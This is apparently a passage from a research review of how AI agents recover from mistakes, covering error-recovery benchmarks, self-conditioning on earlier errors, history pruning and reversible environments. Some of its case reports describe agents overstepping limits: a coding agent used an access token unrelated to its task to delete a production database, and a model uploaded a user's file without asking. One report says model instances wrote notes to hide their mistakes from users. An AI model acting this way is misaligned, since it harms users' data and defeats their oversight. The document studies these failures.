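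The 27% is not a recovery rate per error either, since an agent may recover from several errors before one makes it fail. For example, in *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), where general-purpose agents controlled robots, every successful attempt on the StationeryBench benchmark included at least one failed action, yet the agents recovered from only 32% of their failed actions there.

If the 92% and 37% refer to runs in which a signal appeared, then agents that responded to a signal succeeded about 57% of the time, compared with about 6% for agents that didn't. This difference still doesn't prove that responding caused the success, because easier tasks may produce clearer signals.

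Measuring how often agents recover from an error requires counting errors in both successful and failed runs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Intervene?* for 1,403 errors that general models made in browsers and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, and from 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%.

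When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks. They tended to recognize an error within about a step, but the time they then took to fix it varied much more, sometimes running to dozens of steps.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, but 18% of those on which they recovered from only some, about the same as when they recovered from none (21%). One unrepaired error can make a run fail even if the agent recovers from several others.

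Duan and colleagues also looked for signs that agents learn from their recoveries within a run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. This difference would be expected if agents could reuse a repair from their history. It could also appear without any learning, because some types of error are easier to fix and an agent would tend to recover from those both times.

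Recovery rates per error also depend on what researchers count as an error. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports recovery from 95.0% of errors in passed runs and 73.5% in failed ones, much higher rates than those of Duan and colleagues. But Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, mostly counts errors that the computer reports, such as a missing command or an unknown option. Its count would probably miss a silent change of directory. Agents recovered from 96% of errors in which a file lacked permission to run, where the message is clear and the fix well known. They recovered from only 16% of failures to look up a network address, because the fault was often outside their control.

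### Starting agents from a failure

The benchmark in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the agent developer Letta, has every model recover from the same mistakes, so that none scores well merely because its own mistakes are easy to fix. Letta had a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench. Letta kept the failed runs and had five other models continue from the files and commands that GPT-4o mini left behind.

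The models averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Some of the drop may reflect harder tasks, because the new benchmark leaves out those that GPT-4o mini solved. The change in ranking is more informative, because it shows that how well a model solves tasks from a clean start doesn't fully determine how well it recovers from failures. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third when starting from failures. GPT-5 came first when starting from failures, although it had scored only 20.2% from a clean start.

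Letta also varied how much the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Scores were already lower when the agent received only the altered files, lower still with a summary of the earlier commands, and lowest with the full list, so a record of mistakes can mislead an agent as well as inform it.

Recovery-Bench tests models on mistakes they did not make themselves, and none of those models is a demonstration-tuned agent. *RoboRecover* (2026), from robotics, is a closer test of imitation. It replays the first part of a run that has gone off course and then lets a policy take over. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all six policies succeeded at least 85% of the time from the usual starting positions. The best policy from the off-course positions was π0.5, which is pretrained and learned mainly from demonstrations, and its success rate fell from 94% to 64%. Success from the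 usual positions was a poor guide to recovery, since another policy, UnifoLM, fell from 99% to 48%.

### Learning to recover at test time

An agent can get better at recovering from mistakes across tasks without any training. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that runs alongside an agent and keeps a collection of lessons, called a playbook. At each step, the monitor checks whether the agent's action is valid and, if it isn't, requires the agent to correct it. The monitor also checks the last five steps for subtler problems, such as repeated actions or claims that the results don't support.

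When it finds such trouble, it writes a diagnosis, retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and gives the agent advice for its next step. Ten steps later, without access to the task's score, it judges whether the agent has recovered, and adds a new lesson to the playbook only if it has.

In the main tests, the agent and the monitor both used Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, with its weights frozen. With Sentry, the agent solved 30% of a sample of software repair tasks, up from 20% without it, and its average reward on WebShop, a simulated online store, rose from 0.17 to 0.47.

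A further experiment avoids the selection problem. Ji and colleagues took 200 moments at which Sentry was about to give advice and continued each run twice from the same state, once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. Its final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in the rest. Sentry itself labeled the recoveries, but human reviewers agreed with 82% of the labels they checked.

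Since the advice came from the same model, the agent must often have been able to recover but failed to use that ability. The lessons also helped on new tasks, where a fixed playbook raised the WebShop reward from 0.25 to 0.36. But the reward fell to 0.30 when the agent also had the whole playbook in its context all the time. Advice about failures can do harm when nothing has failed, as can unprompted self-correction. In one run with a similar method, an agent given such lessons found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

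In *Bench2Robust* (2026), giving tool-using agents information during a run about how to recover helped them more than reinforcement learning alone did. Combining the two worked best.

### Why an agent may ignore the evidence

If the ability is there, something must keep models from using it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The *blind spot* is

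1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output)/(accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the source of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model never corrects an error that appears to be its own. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 0.645, so they were much worse at correcting errors that appeared to be their own. Using inserted errors isolates this effect but exaggerates its practical size. Tsui also took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4% to 11%.

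Tsui traced the blind spot to fine-tuning on demonstrations. In ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections shrank its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot also shrank on mathematics problems, although over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had evidently learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

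This is the most direct evidence here about training on demonstrations, but it comes from models answering single questions. An agent's error messages come from its tools rather than its own writing, which might help it escape the blind spot. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) shows that the position of a message still matters. The tests used temporary faults, such as an overloaded server, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of six open models did so at most 37% of the time when the error appeared in the tool's output. When a note in the user's message reported the same error, those five almost always responded correctly.

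Moving the message is only a partial remedy. In their larger tests, Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the history and added a note with brief advice after it. This raised the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points on a benchmark of tool failures, but made no measurable difference on another benchmark that included silent data corruption.

These results mean that the content of the transcripts matters when an agent is tuned on demonstrations. A trainer who keeps only flawless runs may teach the agent to carry on as though its last step were correct. But Vuddanti and colleagues found with Llama that adding recoveries to the transcripts doesn't reliably solve this.

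## How mistakes in the context cause further mistakes

An agent that reads its own history can use it to repair mistakes, but the history can also lead it to make more. A language model learns to continue text the way such text usually continues, so if the last ten answers in a transcript are careless, the most likely eleventh answer is careless too. *Self-conditioning* is this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

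### A long task with easy steps

Sinha and colleagues measured this tendency with an addition task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge because the user chooses the words and the dictionary gives their values, so a mistake can only come from carrying out the steps badly.

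The experiments used two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), with instructions to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would have been free of mistakes through turn 68.

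The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. So the fall means the models made new mistakes more and more often. The models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two of them, so the difficulty lies in keeping track of the total while doing both.

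### Separating length from earlier mistakes

A model's context is longer at turn 100 than at turn 1 and usually contains more mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with others in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

If every earlier answer in the context is correct, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 can't come from past mistakes, so the researchers attribute it to the length of the context. If some earlier answers are wrong and the context is just as long, any further drop comes from the mistakes. Both drops appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But the accuracy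 of these three still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is connected to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, and a list of wrong answers in the prompt is also a set of examples. That would explain why making a model larger doesn't remove self-conditioning.

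### Why thinking helps

Thinking models write out long reasoning before they answer, which they usually learn to do through reinforcement learning. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn more independent of the last. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up all the numbers again from the user's messages, which their mistakes could not have changed.

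The experiment can't separate these reasons, because turning on thinking introduces both the trained reasoning and its deletion. Qwen3 uses the same weights in both modes, so reinforcement learning isn't enough by itself, but it may have changed only how the model behaves when it reasons. Thinking also lets the model do more computation before it answers. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed at adding more than six numbers in one turn, while GPT-5 with thinking could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

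A cleaner test would keep the old reasoning in a thinking model's context and delete it from the context of a model without that training. Sinha and colleagues tried something close to the second half, using models that reason only when prompted to. These models stopped reasoning once their earlier reasoning was removed from the history. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when their history included step-by-step reasoning, so writing out the steps is not enough to prevent it. But this comparison again differs from the Qwen3 one in both the models' training and whether the old reasoning stays in context.

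Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning helps agents recover from errors. In the FrozenLake experiment, reinforcement learning improved an agent's moves after an inserted error but not in ordinary states. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own errors, even when the inserted ones covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

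Thinking doesn't protect a model from mistakes in its own reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes how models reuse a wrong intermediate result later in the same chain of reasoning and make further errors, while their apparent corrections often change the wording but keep the wrong value. The benefit of thinking also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, which depends more on recognizing patterns.

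### Signs of the effect in agents

To see whether agents show the same behavior, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that such runs make up about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. The estimates are rough, because nobody removed the mistakes from the histories to see whether the agent would then have done better, and an agent may repeat a failed search because it can't produce a better one.

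Agents' mistakes tend to follow other mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) labeled the steps of real agent runs in software engineering and computer use. They found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern for an early coding agent based on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

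Clustered errors alone don't show self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes because its context contains earlier ones. Hard tasks produce runs of consecutive errors even if each error is independent of the last. Similarly, a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the error rate per step appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. A bad edit also stays in the project, where it makes the next step harder whatever the transcript contains.

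### Old errors that persist

An error in the context can also do damage without causing a new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far and add two numbers, or report that the record's code had appeared before. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps.

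Serval then changed one count in the model's history, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never returned to the right one. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count, after a median of one step.

By Sinha and colleagues' measure, the model made no further mistakes in the uncorrected runs, since it added 1 correctly every time. But the count on every later line was still wrong, much as in Kääriäinen's sequence. The two-state model represents this persistence as a recovery rate r of zero, and self-conditioning in the running-sum task as a higher error rate δ.

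Text that contains no mistakes can also make the count fail. When Serval inserted irrelevant prose and invented codes before every message, the count failed in all 20 runs, although the effect on the sums was much smaller and possibly zero. In a later experiment over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone. It failed in none when an exact reminder followed the irrelevant text, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and five never recovered.

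Adding a list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognize duplicates but made its count wrong in every run. Without any additions, the error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, although that comparison includes just five late errors on each of two machines. A rising error rate in a long run therefore does not prove self-conditioning.

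### Conversations that do not recover

In ordinary conversation, a model often gives an answer before it has all the facts. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the last message has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

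Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so rewording was not the main cause. The models' best results fell by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results on the same instruction more than doubled. They could often complete the task, but they tended not to recover when an early turn went wrong.

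Thinking did not prevent this. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their single-turn performance, about the same as the other models. Unlike in the running-sum task, the user's early messages don't contain everything the model needs, so it can't work out the right answer afresh at each turn. Its earlier answers also stay in the context even when its reasoning is deleted. Laban and Hayashi found that the reasoning models' answers were a third longer than the other models', and that longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

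*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 2026 models and found smaller losses. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o.

They also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies by replacing every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", keeping the user's messages, and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. This gain is about a seventh of the average gap between the two kinds of conversation, so most of the loss must have another source or come from replies that the model also needed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to misunderstanding what the user wants rather than to limited ability.

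The small average effect combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions and lowered them by 13 points on programming. It turned 51% of failures into successes but 15% of successes into failures. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length had almost the same effect, so length was not the reason.

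Errors also carry over in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It labelled 14% as carrying over an error or an unsuitable habit from an earlier reply. In one example, a user switched from one plotting method to another, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. The researchers retested 96 cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the problem recurred in none of them. This is unsurprising, since an error can hardly carry over once the text containing it is gone.

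### Removing mistakes from the context

One way to reduce mistakes caused by earlier ones is to delete part of the history. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in a Gemma 3 model's context, and the model stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer turns. This suits their task because the model needs only the last total from its history. Asking models to check their earlier totals at every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

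*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening the history on eight agent tasks, including ALFWorld, WebShop and a maze. The table shows average scores. "Periodic clearing" lets the history grow to 12 turns and then cuts it back to the latest turn.

| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Periodic clearing | Periodic clearing with summaries |
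|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every form of shortening beat the full history on average. Wan and colleagues found that when a model writes each word of a reply, it pays unusual attention to words at the same position in its earlier replies, as if they were examples to copy. This copying can happen even when the earlier replies are correct. But shortening can also remove information the agent needs. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini scored 62.0 with its full history and 54.5 with periodic clearing.

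Agents also risk making further mistakes when the history looks clean but the original mistake is still in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each point with different versions of the history.

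When the history still contained the agent's mistake, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%, even though the models could now copy that value. When they instead kept the mistake and added a note beside it giving the correct value, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length.

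In a second test, with simulated everyday apps, they changed the database as well as the history. When an earlier action had no effect, the completion rate was 45% with a message reporting failure and 28% with one reporting success. When the action had worked, the rate was 38% with the failure message and 49% with the success message. Similarly, deleting a coding agent's bad edit from its context removes an example it might copy, but also the only record of what it has to undo.

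### How accumulating mistakes change error growth

In the two-state model, an off-track agent has a fixed error rate δ. With self-conditioning, δ rises as mistakes accumulate, so total error can grow faster than it would at any constant rate. How much faster depends on whether δ rises with the number of mistakes in the context or with their share of it.

Suppose that the chance of a mistake starts at ε and every earlier mistake adds c to it. If the agent never recovers, the expected number of mistakes after T turns is

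(ε/c)·((1 + c)^T − 1)

The expected number of mistakes grows exponentially until the chance of a mistake approaches 1. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.02, it is 0.08 after 50 turns and 0.31 after 100, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the total. With a constant error rate of 0.001, the totals would be 0.05 and 0.10.

Suppose instead that the chance of a mistake on each turn is ε plus half the share of earlier turns that went wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then about 0.09 after 50 turns and 0.19 after 100. Self-conditioning nearly doubles the expected total, which still grows almost in proportion to the number of turns.

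The results at turn 100 could reflect either the share of mistakes in the history or their number, because a history in which a quarter of the answers are wrong also contains about 25 mistakes. Comparing results at turns 50 and 100 with the same share of errors, after subtracting the effect of length, would help tell the two apart.

Neither version conflicts with the classical bound. Self-conditioning can move an agent closer to the worst case, but the bound already assumes the worst case after the first mistake.

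### What decides between repair and repetition

Pretraining text includes forum posts in which a fix follows an error, but also records such as badly kept ledgers, in which one wrong total follows another. A model that predicts text well should be able to continue either, so pretraining can lead a model to correct mistakes or to repeat them. Which it does probably depends first on whether anything in the context shows that a mistake was made.

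In the edited running-sum transcripts, the user names the next word whether the last total was right or wrong. Nothing marks the mistake, so the context resembles a ledger with uncorrected errors. A failed test makes a coding agent's context more like forum posts where people report errors and fix them. Serval's reminders and the truthful notes of Pakhomov and colleagues also helped, by correctly stating facts that were wrong in the history. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often fail to notice their own mistakes but recover because the environment gives them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer more often notice a mistake but stay stuck because they lack such feedback.

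Later training makes the model more or less likely to correct a mistake when the context contains signs of one, depending on whether that training shows or rewards corrections. To make the correction, the agent also needs a source of correct information outside its own output, such as the user's words or the contents of the files.

The running-sum experiment could test the role of feedback if the user replied "incorrect" after each wrong total, without giving the right one. As the share of wrong answers rises, accuracy at turn 100 should then fall less than in the original experiment. Running this test on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining would show whether more pretraining strengthens the response to feedback, the tendency to repeat mistakes, or both.

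## Environments in which mistakes can be undone

An agent's chance of repairing a mistake also depends on its environment. Agents may do better than the worst case partly because most of their mistakes are easy to reverse. That advantage would come from the environment rather than from pretraining, although the agent still has to find the repair.

### Measuring how forgiving an environment is

Imitation theory measures this with the recoverability μ from DAgger's guarantee. Let Q(x, a) be the total reward the expert can expect from state x onwards if the next action is a and the expert chooses every action after it. Foster and colleagues define

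μ = max [Q(x, a*) − Q(x, a)]

where a* is the expert's own action in state x, and the maximum covers all states, actions and steps. Negative differences, where a is better than the expert's action, count as zero. In words, μ is the cost of the worst single mistake if the expert takes over at once. It can't exceed R, the range of the total reward.

For a deterministic expert, DAgger's loss after n runs with expert advice is at most about

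μH·log|Π|/n

where H is the horizon and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The older guarantee for behavior cloning has R in place of μ, so it grows as H² when every step can earn up to 1. Suppose that log|Π|/n is 0.001. With μ = 3, DAgger's bound is 0.3 at 100 steps and 1.2 at 400, ignoring constants. With μ = H, it is 10 and 160, the same as the older bound for cloning.

The log-loss guarantee for a deterministic expert and shared weights avoids quadratic growth whatever the value of μ.

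Because μ is a maximum, a single disastrous action makes it large, even if the agent is very unlikely to take that action. An agent with a command line can usually delete something irreplaceable, so μ is close to R in most real work. In the two-state model, the share q of slips that are irreversible is a better guide to typical performance, since it depends on which mistakes the agent actually makes.

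### A wrong edit and a deleted database

Suppose a task lasts 100 turns and each productive turn earns a reward of 1. At turn 20 the agent edits the wrong file in a project under version control, where a program such as Git stores every committed version. An expert acting from turn 20 onward would have earned 81. If the expert instead takes over just after the mistake, it spends one turn comparing the file with its last committed version and one turn restoring it, then earns 78 on the remaining turns. The mistake therefore reduces the total reward by 3, and the reduction would be the same if the mistake happened at turn 80 or the task lasted 400 turns.

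Version control protects only committed work. If the user had uncommitted changes in the same file, restoring the old version would destroy them and do more harm than the mistake.

If at turn 20 the agent deletes the database the whole task depends on, and nobody has a backup, the expert can earn no reward from then on, so the mistake reduces the total reward by 81. On the first turn, the same mistake would reduce it by 100, which makes μ equal to H. In a task of 400 turns, the loss could be 400.

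When a task is graded only as pass or fail at the end, a wrong edit doesn't affect the grade as long as the agent reverses it before its turns run out, whereas an irreversible deletion fails the task. But a turn limit can make even a reversible mistake permanent. If an edit breaks a finished program on the last permitted turn, the agent can't repair it and fails the task.

### When the agent has to find the repair

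Under the definition of μ, the expert chooses every action after the mistake, but a deployed agent has to choose those actions itself. In Swamy's Loop environment, for example, μ is small, yet a cloned policy can still lose on the order of εH².

In the version-control example, suppose the agent makes the expert's repair 80% of the time and otherwise never gets back to useful work. After the wrong edit at turn 20, it then loses an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 81 = 18.6 turns, or 78.6 turns if the task is 400 turns long. The expert would lose 3 turns in either case. An environment where mistakes can be undone makes a high recovery rate possible, but a cloned agent benefits only when it finds the repair.

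An agent trained with DAgger learns to repair its mistakes from the expert's advice, while an agent trained only on demonstrations has to learn this from pretraining or from repairs that appear in the demonstration transcripts.

### What makes software forgiving

An agent that writes code has protections that a robot or a driver lacks. Tests can reveal a mistake while it is still easy to fix, though they don't reverse it. Undo commands, version histories and backups restore what a mistake destroyed. A *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer that the operator can throw away, keeps damage from reaching anything of value.

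An agent can safely retry a request if the failed attempt changed nothing. But after a timeout, it may not know whether the request went through, and retrying a payment can charge a customer twice.

Other mistakes reach people or systems outside the agent's control. The table compares common mistakes by what remains after the best available repair.

| Mistake | Best available repair | What may remain |
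|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to a committed file | Restore the committed version | Loss of uncommitted changes |
| Damage inside a sandbox | Start a new sandbox | Loss of the work done there |
| Deleted data with a grace period | Cancel the deletion | An interruption in service |
| Message to the wrong person | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |
| Payment to the wrong account | Ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse |
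| Private file put on the internet | Take it down | Other people's copies |

Some side effects stay hidden because the task succeeds. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had to list lakes above a certain size. It found the correct answer by running a program, but the instructions required a citation that a browser could open, so the model uploaded its file to the internet without asking the user and planned to cite that. It would have passed a test that checked only the list of lakes.

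### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software manages bookings for car-rental firms. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

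To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. One request wiped the volume in nine seconds, including the live data and the backups stored on it. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not checked.

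PocketOS's newest other backup was three months old. More than 30 hours after the loss, Railway still couldn't tell the company whether it could recover the more recent data. Meanwhile, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some PocketOS customers could not find records for people arriving to pick up rental cars.

Railway later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab reports on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The lasting damage was the disruption before the recovery, which no backup could reverse. In a less thoroughly documented case from July 2026, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the contents, and the rest was permanently lost, according to the same report.

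Whether the PocketOS deletion counts as recoverable depends on who takes over. Neither PocketOS nor the agent could reverse it, but Railway's engineers could. Eleven days earlier, another customer had asked for help after the same type of request deleted a volume, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

The service's design mattered as much as the agent's mistake. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. An agent can still make the same mistake, but a person can now reverse it. In the two-state model, this change lowers q without changing the agent's error rate.

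A grace period helps only if somebody learns of the mistake before the period ends. Abdelwahab has the impression that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas people stop and ask for help. Agents may also hide what went wrong. IT-Online reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote themselves summaries for later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

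### Testing whether agents can restore an earlier state

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by mouse and keyboard, and often has no single command that reverses its last mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTRACE, a test of whether such agents can put the computer back as it was.

One study estimated how much a perfect repair would help, using 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open model specialized in computer use, had failed. Another model marked the step where each run first went wrong. The researchers then reset the computer, replayed the agent's recorded actions up to an earlier point and let the agent continue from there, five times per task. Resuming partway through the run solved more tasks than starting over with the same number of attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

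Going back that way requires a resettable computer, and live websites and users' own machines can rarely be reset. The main experiment therefore tested whether agents can undo the damage with their own actions.

#### What counts as restored

Bang and colleagues check whether a computer is back in an earlier state by comparing what happens next, since actions that worked from that state before should work again. Matching screenshots are not enough, because a changed settings file may leave the screen looking the same.

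To apply this definition, they first let each agent attempt the benchmark's tasks and kept its successful runs. They then replayed the actions of each run three times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time, so that a later failure would be unlikely to come from chance.

Next they picked a target step within a run and replayed the actions up to it. A copy of the same model then deliberately took the run off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test and up to five in the long one. They kept the case only if the benchmark's scorer then judged the task incomplete.

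The agent under test took over from this faulty state and had a limited number of steps. Bang and colleagues then replayed the rest of the original successful run. They counted the state as restored if the replay completed the task and the screen had also matched the target almost exactly.

For example, the original run might select a text box and then click the button to right-align its text. If the inserted error closed the presentation, the agent has to reopen it at the correct slide. Replaying the two original actions then shows whether the agent has restored the state they need.

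The researchers checked ReTRACE by asking people to decide cases where it disagreed with other ways of judging. People sided with ReTRACE in 82% of its disagreements with a version that did not use the screen, and in 63% of those with a version that used only the screen. They sided with it in 54% of its disagreements with GPT-5.4, only slightly more than half.

#### Agents rarely go back unprompted

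In one condition, the agent continued its task with its full history but no mention of an error, and EvoCUA-32B restored the earlier state in less than 1% of cases on average. The table shows the share of cases restored, by number of steps allowed, in a larger set of OSWorld tests.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
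| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Three of the agents did worse with more steps. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't solve the problem, but another possible explanation is that the scoring is based on the state in which the agent stops. If an agent undoes the error in two steps and spends the next eight finishing the task, it leaves the target state again, and ReTRACE may count that as a failure.

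Restoring a past state is a stricter requirement than completing the task. An agent that picks the wrong font can pick the right one without first restoring the earlier state. Duan and colleagues counted any successful repair and found that agents recovered from more than half of their errors on OSWorld tasks. ReTRACE's percentages are therefore poor estimates of the recovery rate r. They are more relevant to side effects, since an agent that completes the task another way may still leave a file overwritten.

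#### What an instruction changes

In the other condition, Bang and colleagues told the agent to return to the earlier state and showed it a screenshot of the target. This raised the share of restored states by about 18 percentage points on average across the two benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. Agents evidently have some ability to go back that they don't use while pursuing a task, as the results with Sentry also suggested.

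The general models (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen) gained most, and the specialists (EvoCUA and UI-TARS) gained least. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move forward towards a goal may weaken a model's ability to go back. If so, tuning on demonstrations would make agents less able to benefit from environments where mistakes can be undone.

The experiment can't establish this, because it doesn't compare either specialist with the model it was trained from. Each agent also faced errors in its own runs, so the cases differed in difficulty. The specialists also differ greatly from each other. In a further test on OSWorld, with instructions and a written summary of the target state, UI-TARS restored 27–32% of the short cases and EvoCUA 0–4%, depending on the settings. On WindowsAgentArena, the same EvoCUA model restored 14–20%.

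#### Small gains on whole tasks

Bang and colleagues added recovery to full runs. A separate model watched for errors and, when it found one, chose an earlier step to return to. The agent then had ten steps to restore the state at that step before continuing with the later part of its history removed. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed when the agent also received a summary of the target state.

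| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
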